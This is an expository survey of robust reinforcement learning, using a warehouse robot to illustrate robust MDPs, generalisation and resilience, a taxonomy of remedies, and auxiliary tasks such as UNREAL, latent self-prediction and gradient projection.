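# Strategies for robust reinforcement learning: auxiliary tasks, augmentation, heuristics, populations and multi-agent methods

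## What robustness means, and how the remedies were sorted

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total future score. Much of this learning happens in simulators, where the agent can practise easily and a crash does no damage. Real machines have dirty sensors and worn motors, and they run on floors that nobody simulated. A policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) that did well in an idealised environment can then fail catastrophically, even if the environment changes only slightly, according to *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

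Robust reinforcement learning is the search for agents that still perform well under such changes. In *Evaluating the progress of Deep Reinforcement Learning in the real world*, Garau-Luis, Crawley and Cameron (2021) sorted the remedies researchers have tried into thirteen types, including extra learning tasks, altered training data, hand-made rules, populations of agents and methods for several learners at once. How much any of these can achieve depends on the meaning of "robust", which varies across the literature.

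### The task and the learner

The standard model for the task of a robot that carries boxes from warehouse shelves to a packing station is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has five parts: a set of states $S$ (the robot's position, speed, load and battery charge); a set of actions $A$ (such as voltages for the wheel motors); transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$; a reward $r(s,a)$; and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that affects the future, so the state here has to include the battery charge.

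People choose the reward. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, a robot arm earns +1 for each object it puts in place and gets a small penalty for jerky movement. Another robot in the chapter collects empty cans and loses 3 whenever its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. Both rules could apply to the warehouse robot.

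The policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state, and in modern work it is usually a neural network. Its job is to earn a high return, the discounted sum of rewards from some moment $t$ onwards:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Kevin Murphy's overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), gives a worked example with $\gamma = 0.99$. A reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so discounting slightly favours the quicker route. With $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward would count.

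The value function $V_\pi(s)$ is the return to expect from state $s$ under policy $\pi$, and $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the first action is $a$. The agent usually does not know the transition probabilities, so it has to estimate values from experience. After one step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, a common update is

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. Suppose the robot's estimate for the entrance of an aisle is 5. It drives in, earns nothing, and ends up behind a parked pallet truck, at a spot with an estimate of 3. Ignoring the discount, the bracket comes to −2, and the estimate for the entrance drops by a fraction of that.

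Many methods train both an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which is a second network that estimates value. Training makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the critic's estimate and less likely if it turned out worse. Without an estimate to compare against, the learning signal can be so noisy that training is very slow.

The robot does not see the full state either. Its camera shows the aisle ahead, which may look like five others, and no sensor measures wheel wear. Researchers model this with a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent receives an observation $o$ with probability $O(o \mid s)$ instead of the state. A policy that uses only the latest observation then does worse than it could. The usual fixes are to give it the last few observations together, or to use a recurrent network, which carries a summary of the past from step to step. Dulac-Arnold,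 Mankowitz and Hester (2019) point out in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* that hidden wear can look like non-stationarity (the environment seems to change over time) or randomness (each robot seems to behave differently).

### Three objectives under one name

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library and benchmark of robust algorithms, distinguishes six kinds of shift between training and deployment, illustrated here with a warehouse robot: observation shift (dust on the lens), action shift (a motor turns the wheel less than the policy commanded), dynamics shift (a wet floor), reward or cost shift (energy becomes more expensive), timing shift (a slow wireless link) and a shift in what the task's cues mean (red labels now mark returns instead of fragile goods). Robustness is how well a policy keeps its return under shifts like these, though this definition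 leaves open how to measure "how well".

Write $J(\pi; M)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ in environment $M$. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the return in the training environment $M_0$:

$$J_{\text{train}}(\pi) = J(\pi; M_0)$$

An alternative is to average over many environments. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write this with a contextual MDP, in which a context $c$ stays fixed within an episode and settles everything about the environment except the available actions. For the robot, $c$ might hold the floor friction, the lighting and the shelf layout. With $p(c)$ as the distribution of contexts, the objective is

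$$J_{\text{avg}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c)}\,[\,J(\pi; M_c)\,]$$

Or one can look at the worst case. Let $\mathcal{P}$, the uncertainty set, hold every transition function that the designer wants to guard against. An MDP with such a set in place of a single transition function is a robust MDP, and its objective is the lowest return that any member of the set can produce:

$$J_{\text{worst}}(\pi) = \inf_{P \in \mathcal{P}} J(\pi; P)$$

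A different policy can be best under each of the three objectives. Suppose the warehouse floor is dry 60% of the time, dusty 30% and wet 10%, and that training used only a dry floor. Suppose also that three policies earn the following invented returns.

| Policy | Dry floor (training) | Dusty floor | Wet floor | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | **100** | 70 | 10 | 82.0 | 10 |
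| Steady | 92 | 88 | 50 | **86.6** | 50 |
| Cautious | 80 | 79 | 75 | 79.2 | **75** |

Nobody can call one of these the robust policy without first saying which column counts.

The robust MDP has the most developed theory of the three. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe it as a game. The agent picks an action to raise its return, and an imaginary opponent, "nature", picks transition probabilities from the uncertainty set to lower it. Say that a ramp is a shortcut to the packing station: crossing it earns 10, slipping costs 20, and the long way round earns a sure 4. If the data put the chance of a safe crossing at 0.9, the ramp is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, and the robot should take it. If the designer knows only that the chance lies between 0.7 and 0.95, nature picks 0.7, the ramp is worth 7 − 6 = 1, and the robot should go round. An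 algorithm can repeat this calculation at every state, with a pessimistic version of the usual value equation:

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,V(s') \Big]$$

This form assumes that conditions can vary separately for every state and action, a property called rectangularity. Real uncertainties are often linked. For example, one humid day makes every ramp slippery at once. Modeling these links generally makes the problem much harder to solve. The problem is easier without them but also more pessimistic, because the worst case may then combine conditions that never occur together.

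Pessimism is also the main complaint about worst-case objectives in general. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) describes them as overly pessimistic because they treat the environment as an adversary. Less conservative methods take an expectation over part of the uncertainty set. *Improving Controller Generalization with Dimensionless Markov Decision Processes* (2025) contrasts worst-case methods, which consider only a subset of possible models that includes the most pessimistic ones, with a Bayesian average, which weights every possible model by its likelihood. However, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues argued in 2019 that the worst-off user, or the object a gripper handles worst, may matter more than the average reward.

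Averaging performance over possible conditions requires their probabilities, which nobody may know for a new warehouse, and a rare disaster barely changes the result. Judging a policy by its worst case requires only a set of possible conditions, but somebody has to decide what to include. If the set is wide enough, the best policy may be not to move at all.

### Generalisation and recovery

Generalisation is the wider idea. Kirk and colleagues measure it by the gap between a policy's average return on the contexts it trained on and its average return on the test contexts:

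$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = J_{\text{avg}}(\pi;\, C_{\text{train}}) - J_{\text{avg}}(\pi;\, C_{\text{test}})$$

On Procgen, a benchmark of computer-generated game levels, agents train on 200 levels of a game and are then tested on the full range. The gap between the training and test scores is a poor measure by itself, since a robot that never delivers a box has a gap of zero. Kirk and colleagues treat robust reinforcement learning as one sub-problem of generalisation, where the designer's model of the environment is wrong and the method optimises for the worst case. A new shelf layout or an unfamiliar instruction is also a generalisation problem, although nothing has disturbed the robot. Kirk and colleagues also doubt that anyone can improve every kind of generalisation at once, since a method that helps with one kind of difference may do harm with another.

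Resilience is about what happens after a disturbance. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define the two apart. For robustness, the disturbance $u$ acts throughout the episode, and they take the average return over a distribution $\mathcal{U}$ of disturbances. For resilience, the episode starts at time $t_u$ in a state $s_u$ that a disturbance has already spoiled, and nothing further goes wrong:

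$$J_{\text{resilience}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \mathcal{U}}\,\mathbb{E}_{s_u \sim \rho_u}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t \ge t_u} \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_{t_u} = s_u \Big]$$

where $\rho_u$ is the distribution of spoiled starting states. A forklift knocks the robot sideways and drives off, and the score is what the robot earns from there. Their robustness, it should be noted, is an average, where the robust-MDP literature means a worst case by the same word. Even within their study the usage varies: for changes to the environment's physical settings they sample 50 runs and report the worst.

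The distinction matters because a policy can have either property without the other. In case studies, Li and colleagues found policies that coped with persistent noise but could not recover from unusual starting states, often because training had rarely included such states. They also found policies that recovered from unusual starting states but failed under persistent noise because they lacked fine control. They saw evidence that both kinds of policy confused situations that look alike but require slightly different responses.

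Papers differ on where robustness ends and resilience begins. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (2026) defines resilience as both absorbing a disruption and recovering from it. It measures resilience by comparing a disrupted run with an undisturbed one and marking the onset, the worst point and the end of recovery. The absorbing part is close to what Li and colleagues count as robustness, so a resilience score from one paper is not comparable with a score from the other.

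### Nine challenges, then eighteen

A shift is a difference between training and deployment. A challenge is any property of a task that makes learning or deployment hard, whether or not there is a shift. The best-known list of challenges comes from Dulac-Arnold and colleagues (2019), who named nine. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reordered the nine and gave each one except explainability a formal definition and a set of simulated test environments. Garau-Luis and colleagues then extended the list.

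| Challenge in the list of nine | In the warehouse | In the 2021 list |
|---|---|---|
| Learning offline from fixed logs | Only records of the old controller exist | Kept |
| Learning on the real system from few samples | Every trial costs robot time | Kept |
| Large state and action spaces | Camera images, many motors | Kept |
| Safety constraints | Never hit a person | Kept |
| Partial observability, which can look like non-stationarity or randomness | Unseen wheel wear | Three separate entries |
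| Multi-objective or poorly specified reward | Speed against energy and wear | Two separate entries |
| Acting in real time | Braking within milliseconds | Left out |
| Delays in sensors, actuators or rewards | A slow wireless link | Kept |
| Explainable policies | Staff ask why the robot blocked an aisle | Left out |

Garau-Luis and colleagues dropped real-time action because they thought researchers rarely address it in isolation. They also set aside explainability, which they grouped with fairness and privacy as a societal concern that goes beyond hard learning problems. They added eight entries to the remaining ten: learning from massive amounts of data, finding a good representation of the task, transfer to other systems or environments, long trajectories (where it is hard to tell which early turn earned the reward at the end of the shift), several agents at once, reasoning about actions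 not taken, stability after deployment, and the combination of many of these challenges.

The eighteenth entry differs from the others because it covers combinations of them. It is on the list because real tasks seldom pose one difficulty at a time, as Dulac-Arnold and colleagues had stressed when they built a benchmark that combines several. Garau-Luis and colleagues found few papers on combinations, and no work that directly addressed stability after deployment for real-world systems.

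### Thirteen types of remedy

For each challenge, Garau-Luis and colleagues collected the proposed methods and grouped them by how they work. Eight of these types need only a brief description. Meta-learning uses an outer learner to tune the inner one. Mathematical guarantees are theorems that a safety or robustness condition holds. Neural network architectures are designs taken from deep learning, such as recurrent networks. "RL theory" adapts formal frameworks such as the POMDP to neural networks. Embeddings and latent spaces compress what the agent sees. Reward estimation or modification changes the score. Deriving a model means learning how the environment works and using that knowledge to plan. Pruning and masking discard unhelpful actions or data.

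The other five are as follows, largely in the review's own words and with its own examples.

| Type | Definition | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary tasks | Extra tasks for the agent that together "increase robustness against the challenge" | Multitask learning; self-supervised learning when no reward exists; hierarchies of subtasks on long trajectories |
| Data augmentation | "Rely on different data augmentation and data wrangling techniques" | Randomisation for transfer; augmentation against non-stationarity and randomness |
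| Heuristics | "Use human-crafted rules or processes to address the challenge" | Merging several objectives into one number; tuning hyperparameters (settings fixed before training) |
| Population-based methods | Several agents with "slightly different parameters/objectives", and a search for the best among them | Populations under partial observability; populations with different objectives |
| Multi-agent specific | "Solutions specific to the multiagent challenge that can not be mapped to other challenges" | Agents that each learn independently; separate actors with one central critic; hybrids |

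The definitions sort methods by different criteria. Auxiliary tasks are defined by what the agent learns, heuristics by who made the rule, and multi-agent methods by which challenge they address. The definition of data augmentation more or less repeats the name. A weighted sum of objectives is a hand-made rule, but it also changes the reward, so it could fit either type. The phrase "robustness against the challenge" is also vague. A robot that must balance speed against battery wear faces a challenge even if its warehouse never changes, and coping with that trade-off differs from maintaining return when the environment changes.

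Garau-Luis and colleagues, who presented the work at a 2021 workshop on reinforcement learning for real life, describe the table as their own view of the literature, "open to different interpretations". The work is a literature review, with no experiments comparing the types. An entry shows that somebody tried an approach against a challenge, generally on its own and in most cases in simulation, but not that the approach beat the alternatives. They name the poor understanding of design trade-offs as one of five gaps in the field, and they suspect that an engineer with a real system to run would not find it obvious which approach to try. The types and the challenges also do not correspond one to one.

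### Two other ways to sort

Kirk and colleagues sort methods into three groups, starting from the gap between training and test. The first group brings the two closer together, the second handles the differences that remain, and the third deals with problems specific to reinforcement learning or improves the optimisation. Data augmentation and randomised simulators belong to the first group, as does worst-case optimisation, because they reason that it brings the training objective closer to what the test will measure. Data augmentation could also fit the second group, since it can be seen as teaching the network which differences to ignore, but they keep it in the first for clarity. They deliberately exclude problems among several learners from the survey.

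Chen and colleagues sort methods by what they change. Learner-centric methods change the objective or the update rule, and data-centric methods change the experience that the agent learns from. When the agent can still interact with an environment, the counterparts of data-centric methods are environment-centric methods, which perturb that environment. Chen and colleagues also label each robust method with the shift it is meant to counter, which makes the claim of robustness testable. The 2021 table has no such labels. Randomising the simulator's physics, for instance, is an environment-centric method that targets dynamics shift. These categories also overlap in places. RSC, for example, weakens misleading correlations between the task and its visual cues by learning from counterfactual versions of the agent's experience. It is classed as data-centric when the agent learns from fixed logs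 and as learner-centric when the agent learns by acting.

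## Auxiliary tasks: learning something extra alongside the main task

The warehouse robot earns a reward when a box reaches the packing station. An untrained robot that drives at random may go thousands of steps without a delivery, and during that time it learns almost nothing from the reward. Its camera still produces many new images a second. An auxiliary task is an extra prediction or control problem that turns this experience into a learning signal. The agent works on it alongside the main task, solely to improve at that main task.

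### How a second loss changes the encoder

A typical deep agent has an encoder, a network that compresses each observation $o$ into a short list of numbers $z = f_\theta(o)$, where $\theta$ stands for the encoder's parameters. Small networks called heads then take $z$ as input: one chooses actions, another estimates value. An auxiliary task adds one more head, and training minimises a combined loss:

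$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \beta L_{\text{aux}}$$

$L_{\text{RL}}$ is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, $L_{\text{aux}}$ is the error on the extra task, and $\beta$ sets how much the extra task counts. Choosing $\beta$ is like choosing the weights in any other trade-off between objectives.

In each training step the encoder computes $z$, every head computes its output from $z$, and each output yields an error. Backpropagation, the procedure that works out how each parameter contributed to an error, carries these errors back from the heads. They meet at $z$, where they add up, and the sum goes on into the encoder:

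$$\nabla_\theta L = \left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{RL}}}{\partial z} + \beta\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{aux}}}{\partial z}\right)\frac{\partial z}{\partial \theta}$$

Suppose the robot's extra task is to predict how far it will be from the nearest shelf one second from now. Before the first delivery, the first term in the bracket carries little information. The second term provides a training signal at every step, and it shrinks only if the encoder learns to pick out shelves. When a reward comes, $z$ already represents shelves, so the policy head has less to learn. The auxiliary error doesn't directly update the policy head, and an engineer can delete the extra head after training.

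Nasir, James and colleagues (2026) observe in *State Trace Rationale as Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* that auxiliary tasks help most when the target matters for the main task and the agent cannot read it off the current observation. To predict such a target, the encoder has to retain information about the past or infer something hidden. Predicting the brightness of the current image would satisfy neither condition, so it would help little.

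In most auxiliary tasks, the agent learns to predict something, such as the next reward, the next observation, the encoder's next output, the action that links two observations, or a hidden variable available only from the simulator. Others are control problems, in which the agent learns an extra policy or value function for an artificial reward, called a pseudo-reward. Still others are parts of the main task, such as picking up a box. Garau-Luis and colleagues include hierarchies of these subtasks among auxiliary tasks.

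The choice of target also determines where the method can run. *Auxiliary Tasks Speed Up Learning PointGoal Navigation* (2020) uses only targets that the agent can compute from its own experience, so that the method works on real robots as well as in simulators. This restriction rules out depth prediction, which makes the same navigation task much easier to learn but needs extra supervision.

### UNREAL: learning to control the pixels

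The best-known early example is UNREAL, an agent introduced in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016). It adds three auxiliary tasks to A3C, an actor-critic method that runs many copies of the agent in parallel.

In pixel control, the agent learns how to change what it sees. A 20 × 20 grid divides the central 80 × 80 pixels of the image, and each cell gives a pseudo-reward equal to the average change in its pixels since the last frame. For every cell and action, an extra head estimates how much discounted change the agent could cause. These 400 small control problems serve only to shape the agent's features, and the agent never acts on their solutions. The reasoning is that large visual changes often accompany important events.

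For reward prediction, the network receives three recent frames and has to classify the next reward as positive, negative or zero. Because rewards are rare, Jaderberg and colleagues drew half of the training examples from moments just before a non-zero reward. Such a skewed sample would distort a value function, but nothing uses the reward predictor to choose actions, so the skew does no damage there. The remaining task, value replay, fits the value function again on experience from a buffer that holds the last 2,000 steps. The full loss is

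$$L_{\text{UNREAL}} = L_{\text{A3C}} + \lambda_{\text{VR}} L_{\text{VR}} + \lambda_{\text{PC}} \sum_{c} L_Q^{(c)} + \lambda_{\text{RP}} L_{\text{RP}}$$

with one weight each for value replay, pixel control (summed over the cells $c$) and reward prediction.

UNREAL averaged 87% of an expert human's score on 13 levels of Labyrinth, a first-person 3D game, compared with 54% for plain A3C. It matched A3C's best performance in about a tenth of the steps. On 57 Atari games, UNREAL's mean score was 880% of the human score and its median was 250%, so a few games with very high scores must have raised the mean.

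These figures come from the three best runs among 50 random settings of the learning rate and exploration bonus, so they show how a well-tuned agent performs. Jaderberg and colleagues also report better "robustness", meaning that more of the 50 settings worked. That is useful to an engineer, but it differs from an agent's ability to maintain its return when the floor is wet.

On three navigation levels, learning to control pixel changes worked better than two simpler tasks, predicting those changes and reconstructing the image. Prediction worked better than reconstruction, which sped up early learning but led to a lower final score than plain A3C. The paper attributes this lower score to the agent learning to reconstruct irrelevant parts of the scene, while rewarding objects were rarely in view.

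### Subtasks that the agent carries out

Unlike UNREAL, Scheduled Auxiliary Control lets the auxiliary policies move the robot. *Learning by Playing* (Martin Riedmiller and colleagues at DeepMind, 2018) introduced it for tasks with very sparse rewards, such as stacking one block on another. The designer adds simple pseudo-rewards, such as one for touching a block and one for moving it, and the agent learns a separate policy for each. At intervals within an episode, a scheduler picks the next policy to run, either at random or based on which choices have tended to lead to the main reward. Every policy learns from the data collected by all of them.

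The auxiliary tasks help here largely by improving exploration. Random arm movements almost never stack two blocks, but an arm that has learned to lift and carry blocks will sometimes set one on top of another by chance, and the main policy can learn from that.

Subtasks can also serve as teachers. Harish, Heck and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning via Auxiliary Task Distillation*, trained a simulated robot to carry an object from one place in a house to another within 1,500 steps. Its auxiliary tasks were parts of the job, such as picking, placing and opening a fridge. A single network learns everything at once, and a label $T_i$ in its input marks the current task, with $T_0$ for the full job. Besides the usual losses, training includes a distillation term:

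$$\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i(s)\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi^{T_0}(o)\,\|\,\pi^{T_i}(o)\big)$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the action probabilities for the full job differ from those for subtask $i$, and $w_i(s)$ is large when that subtask is relevant. Near a closed drawer with the object inside, the term pushes the main policy to act as it would if its only task were to open the drawer.

The robot succeeded in 52% of unseen evaluation episodes, against 23% for the strongest earlier method, which learned from expert demonstrations. Without the distillation term, the robot never succeeded. Practising the subtasks with shared parameters was therefore not enough in this case, and the behaviour learned on them also had to be transferred to the main task. Computing the weights $w_i$ requires the simulator's full state and an ideal task plan, but only during training.

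Harish and colleagues also tried a curriculum, which presents easier tasks first and harder ones later, and it scored 0%. Curricula and auxiliary tasks both use easy problems, but a curriculum changes the agent's training task over time, while an auxiliary task adds a second loss term that is optimised alongside the first. A subtask curriculum is therefore not an auxiliary task by the definition above. A hierarchy of skills is a borderline case, because practising a skill is auxiliary if it only improves a single policy, but if the final agent calls separately trained skills one after another, those skills are components of the agent. Errors can then build up at the transitions between skills.

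### Predicting one's own features

To predict the next camera image, a network has to predict every scratch on the floor. Latent self-prediction replaces the image with a smaller target, the encoder's own output one step later:

$$L_{\text{aux}} = \big\|\, g(f_\theta(o_t), a_t) - \text{sg}\big[f_{\bar\theta}(o_{t+1})\big] \,\big\|^2$$

The predictor $g$ takes the current features and the action. The stop-gradient symbol sg means that training treats the target as fixed and does not adjust the encoder through it. The target encoder's parameters $\bar\theta$ are either a copy of $\theta$ or a slowly moving average of it, $\bar\theta \leftarrow \tau\bar\theta + (1-\tau)\theta$. With $\tau = 0.99$, $\bar\theta$ moves 1% of the way towards $\theta$ at each update.

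This loss can be minimized without learning anything useful. If the encoder maps every image to the same constant and the predictor outputs that constant, the error is zero, but the robot cannot tell an aisle from a wall. This failure is called representational collapse.

*Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the features avoid collapse because of the stop-gradient and a predictor that learns much faster than the encoder. In an experiment the paper describes, the features began to collapse as soon as either was missing.

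A linear model makes the reason visible. Let the matrix $\Phi$ have one row per state and one column per feature, let $P^\pi$ hold the transition probabilities under the policy, and let $F$ be the best linear predictor for the current features. Training then changes the features according to

$$\frac{d\Phi}{dt} = \big(I - \Phi(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^\top\big)\, P^\pi \Phi F^\top$$

The bracket removes any part of the change that is a combination of the existing features, so every change is at right angles to them. This keeps $\Phi^\top\Phi$, which contains the information about the lengths of the feature columns and the angles between them, at its starting value. Features that start out different therefore cannot all shrink to zero or merge into one. *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy's overview, notes that the proof covers linear encoders and a fixed policy. Real agents have deep encoders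 and constantly changing policies, so the proof is a good explanation of why their features don't collapse but doesn't guarantee that they won't.

The main task helps too, because a value head cannot assign different returns to states that look identical to it. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, prove something stronger. If the features predict their own next values and also support the correct optimal values $Q$, then they already determine the expected reward:

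$$r(z,a) = Q(z,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q(z',a')\big]$$

This is the usual value equation solved for the reward. A separate reward-prediction head is therefore redundant in theory, so Ni and colleagues propose an algorithm whose only auxiliary loss is self-prediction.

### Self-prediction or reconstruction?

Theoretical work long suggested that reconstructing observations should give better features than self-prediction, but self-prediction did better on many benchmarks. *When does Self-Prediction help?* (Voelcker, Kastner and colleagues, 2024) attributes this conflict to the fact that theoretical work had analyzed each loss alone, whereas the benchmark agents combined it with value learning.

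In a linear analysis, reconstruction alone finds the top singular vectors of $P^\pi$, which are the best small set of features when any reward is possible. Self-prediction tends towards eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. These features persist, because if $P^\pi v = \lambda v$, the expected value of the feature one step later is $\lambda$ times its current value. The two sets coincide when $P^\pi$ is symmetric. When they differ, singular vectors often work better, so reconstruction is generally the stronger choice if no other loss trains the encoder.

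In this analysis, self-prediction is a better auxiliary task for value learning than reconstruction. One reason is that reconstruction is more sensitive to how the state appears to the agent. If someone repaints the shelves and changes the camera, every state produces a different image but remains recognisable. In the linear model, the solutions for self-prediction and value learning stay the same apart from a change of coordinates. The solution for reconstruction can change entirely, because it depends on which differences between images are large.

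Voelcker and colleagues model a distracting background, such as an advertising screen on the warehouse wall, as a second process that runs beside the task and never affects the reward. A reconstruction loss still penalises the encoder for every error in reproducing the screen. Self-prediction can also favour the screen, because a slowly changing advertisement persists from step to step and so, by the same algebra, can produce a large eigenvalue. The value loss therefore has to favour the features that matter for the task. Experiments on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, partly confirmed the predictions, with surprising exceptions in some games.

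Distractions that a model can learn to predict seem to be the hardest to handle. *Policy-shaped prediction* (2024) tests agents on complex backgrounds of this kind. DreamerV3, an agent that learns partly by reconstructing images, reproduced the background but sometimes blurred or lost the robot's own body. Backgrounds that no model could learn to predict caused less trouble.

If the designer knows which parts of the image matter, a simple fix is to reconstruct only those parts. *Make the Pertinent Salient* (Kim, Lanier and colleagues, 2024) uses masks to blank out everything except the robot and the objects it has to handle, and makes the result Dreamer's reconstruction target. The agent still receives the full image, so it needs no masks after training. With exact masks from the simulator, it performed as well with distractions as an ordinary agent did without distractions. Approximate masks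 from a segmentation model tuned on one, five or ten labelled examples often worked as well. The method fails when nobody can say in advance which pixels matter, and Kim and colleagues give Atari as an example.

Recent agents also combine the targets. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) uses both self-prediction and next-image prediction. It places a small adapter network between the shared features and the self-prediction target, so that this loss constrains the shared features less directly. Reconstruction may not help when the input is a few sensor readings instead of an image. *Improving Reinforcement Learning Efficiency with Auxiliary Tasks in Non-Visual Environments* (2023) always includes the raw readings in the features, so a network could reconstruct them by copying.

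### Is a world model an auxiliary task?

Dreamer and related agents learn a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will respond, and then train the policy on imagined experience generated by that model. Garau-Luis and colleagues gave "deriving a model" its own type, yet Kim and colleagues call Dreamer's image reconstruction an auxiliary task. Both labels make sense because they describe different parts of Dreamer. The policy learns from the model's predicted states and rewards and could not be trained without them. The image decoder is auxiliary because it only shapes the features.

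Other designs are harder to classify. In *Beyond Isolation* (2026), the encoder learns to predict rewards, dynamics and the end of an episode, on a schedule separate from policy learning. These predictions look just like auxiliary tasks, but the reinforcement-learning loss never updates the encoder, so the two losses do not compete there. In *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Echchahed and Castro (2025) classify methods differently, with separate classes for auxiliary tasks, data augmentation and contrastive learning, though they note that some methods are hybrids. Contrastive learning pulls together the features of related inputs (often two altered versions of one image) and pushes others apart. In practice, a contrastive loss is usually added to training as an $L_{\text{aux}}$ like any other.

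### When the extra task does harm

Reconstruction gave poor results as an auxiliary task in 2016, an early sign that auxiliary tasks do not always help. *What makes useful auxiliary tasks in reinforcement learning* (2022) described the evidence on pixel control, reward prediction and next-state prediction as mixed, with large gains in some cases and marginal ones in others.

More direct evidence comes from REPPO, a robot-control algorithm that Voelcker, Brunnbauer and colleagues (2025) presented in *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization*. REPPO uses a latent self-prediction loss by default. Removing this loss changed average performance on a suite of simulated control tasks little when each update used 131,072 steps of experience, but hurt it more clearly at 32,768 steps. These averages combined opposite effects, since the loss was crucial for learning in some environments and detrimental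 in others. The researchers conjecture that the loss preserves information in the network when rewards are uninformative and hinders learning when the reward signal is good enough, but they did not test this explanation separately. They advise practitioners to check whether the loss helps on their own task.

One mechanism for such harm is gradient conflict. Take an encoder with two parameters, and suppose that the gradients of the two losses are

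$$g_{\text{RL}} = (2, 1), \qquad g_{\text{aux}} = (-3, 1)$$

Their dot product is $2 \times (-3) + 1 \times 1 = -5$. Because it is negative, a small gradient descent step on one loss raises the other. Each training update moves the parameters against the combined gradient $g_{\text{RL}} + \beta g_{\text{aux}}$, so for a small step size $\eta$, the main loss falls by $\eta$ times the dot product of the combined gradient with $g_{\text{RL}}$.

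| Update | Combined gradient | Change in main loss |
|---|---|---|
| Main task only ($\beta = 0$) | (2, 1) | −5η |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | (0.5, 1.5) | −2.5η |
| $\beta = 1$ | (−1, 2) | 0 |
| $\beta = 2$ | (−4, 3) | +5η |
| $\beta = 1$, with projection | (1, 3) | −5η |

At $\beta = 1$ the auxiliary task cancels all progress on the main one, and at $\beta = 2$ the agent gets worse at its job. The last row shows a remedy called gradient projection, which removes the part of the auxiliary gradient that opposes the main gradient:

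$$g'_{\text{aux}} = g_{\text{aux}} - \frac{g_{\text{aux}} \cdot g_{\text{RL}}}{\|g_{\text{RL}}\|^2}\, g_{\text{RL}} = (-3, 1) + (2, 1) = (-1, 2)$$

The new vector is at right angles to $g_{\text{RL}}$, so adding it doesn't harm the main task, at least for small steps. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Tianhe Yu and colleagues, 2020) popularised the idea for settings where every task matters and each gradient is adjusted to reduce conflict with the others. With an auxiliary task, only the auxiliary gradient needs to be adjusted.

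Goldfeder, So and Lipson (2025), in *Generating Auxiliary Tasks with Reinforcement Learning*, describe further options from supervised learning. GradNorm balances the sizes of the tasks' gradients, and SLGrad weights each training example by how well its gradient aligns with the main task's. Their own method trains an agent to invent the auxiliary labels. It raised accuracy on a 20-category image-classification benchmark from 71.9% without an auxiliary task to 76.2%, slightly above the 75.5% achieved with human-made labels. Unlike image labels, which are fixed and exact, reinforcement-learning gradients are noisy estimates that change with the policy, so a conflict measured in one batch may be due to chance. Projection also doesn't help if the extra task does harm by filling a small encoder with irrelevant detail.

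### Language as a target

If auxiliary losses help most when the reward gives little information, they should suit sparse-reward tasks with hidden rules. Nasir and colleagues tested a method called STRAT on such tasks in September 2026. STRAT trains an agent to predict a short text about its situation: its position and heading, the goal, the current subgoal, whether its last action brought it closer, and what it is carrying. The simulator generates the text by filling in a fixed template of 90 tokens (word-like units), of which 24 can vary. The policy never receives the text as input, and the loss is the average error over the tokens.

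The paper compares STRAT with an otherwise identical agent on 60 small grid-world puzzles, using ten random seeds. Each agent sees only a 5 × 5 patch of the grid, isn't told the goal or the rules, and gets a single reward at the end if it succeeds.

| Type of puzzle (15 each) | Result |
|---|---|
| Goal object already on the grid | Both agents solve it |
| Agent must make the goal object, then reach or hold it | STRAT better on all 15 |
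| Agent must make the object and put it beside another | STRAT better on 40%; both fail on the rest |
| An earlier step requires lining up two objects | Both fail |

The auxiliary loss helps when the reward is scarce but still within reach. It cannot supply a reward that the agent never finds. Part of the gain may come from information rather than language, since the target text contains the hidden goal and subgoals, which the comparison agent never receives in any form. Yet in tests on individual puzzles, a text with only the goal and subgoal did badly, while one with only position and progress did well. Nasir and colleagues conclude that the agent needs every part of the description, but in their results for one puzzle, two shortened versions did better on average than the full text.

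Language models have been trained on similar targets. *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (2026) derives extra tasks for chess from the board. The model learns to manipulate the written position, state facts such as where pieces stand, and predict which moves are legal and what they lead to. None of these tasks needs additional labels for the target task.

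### Learning after deployment

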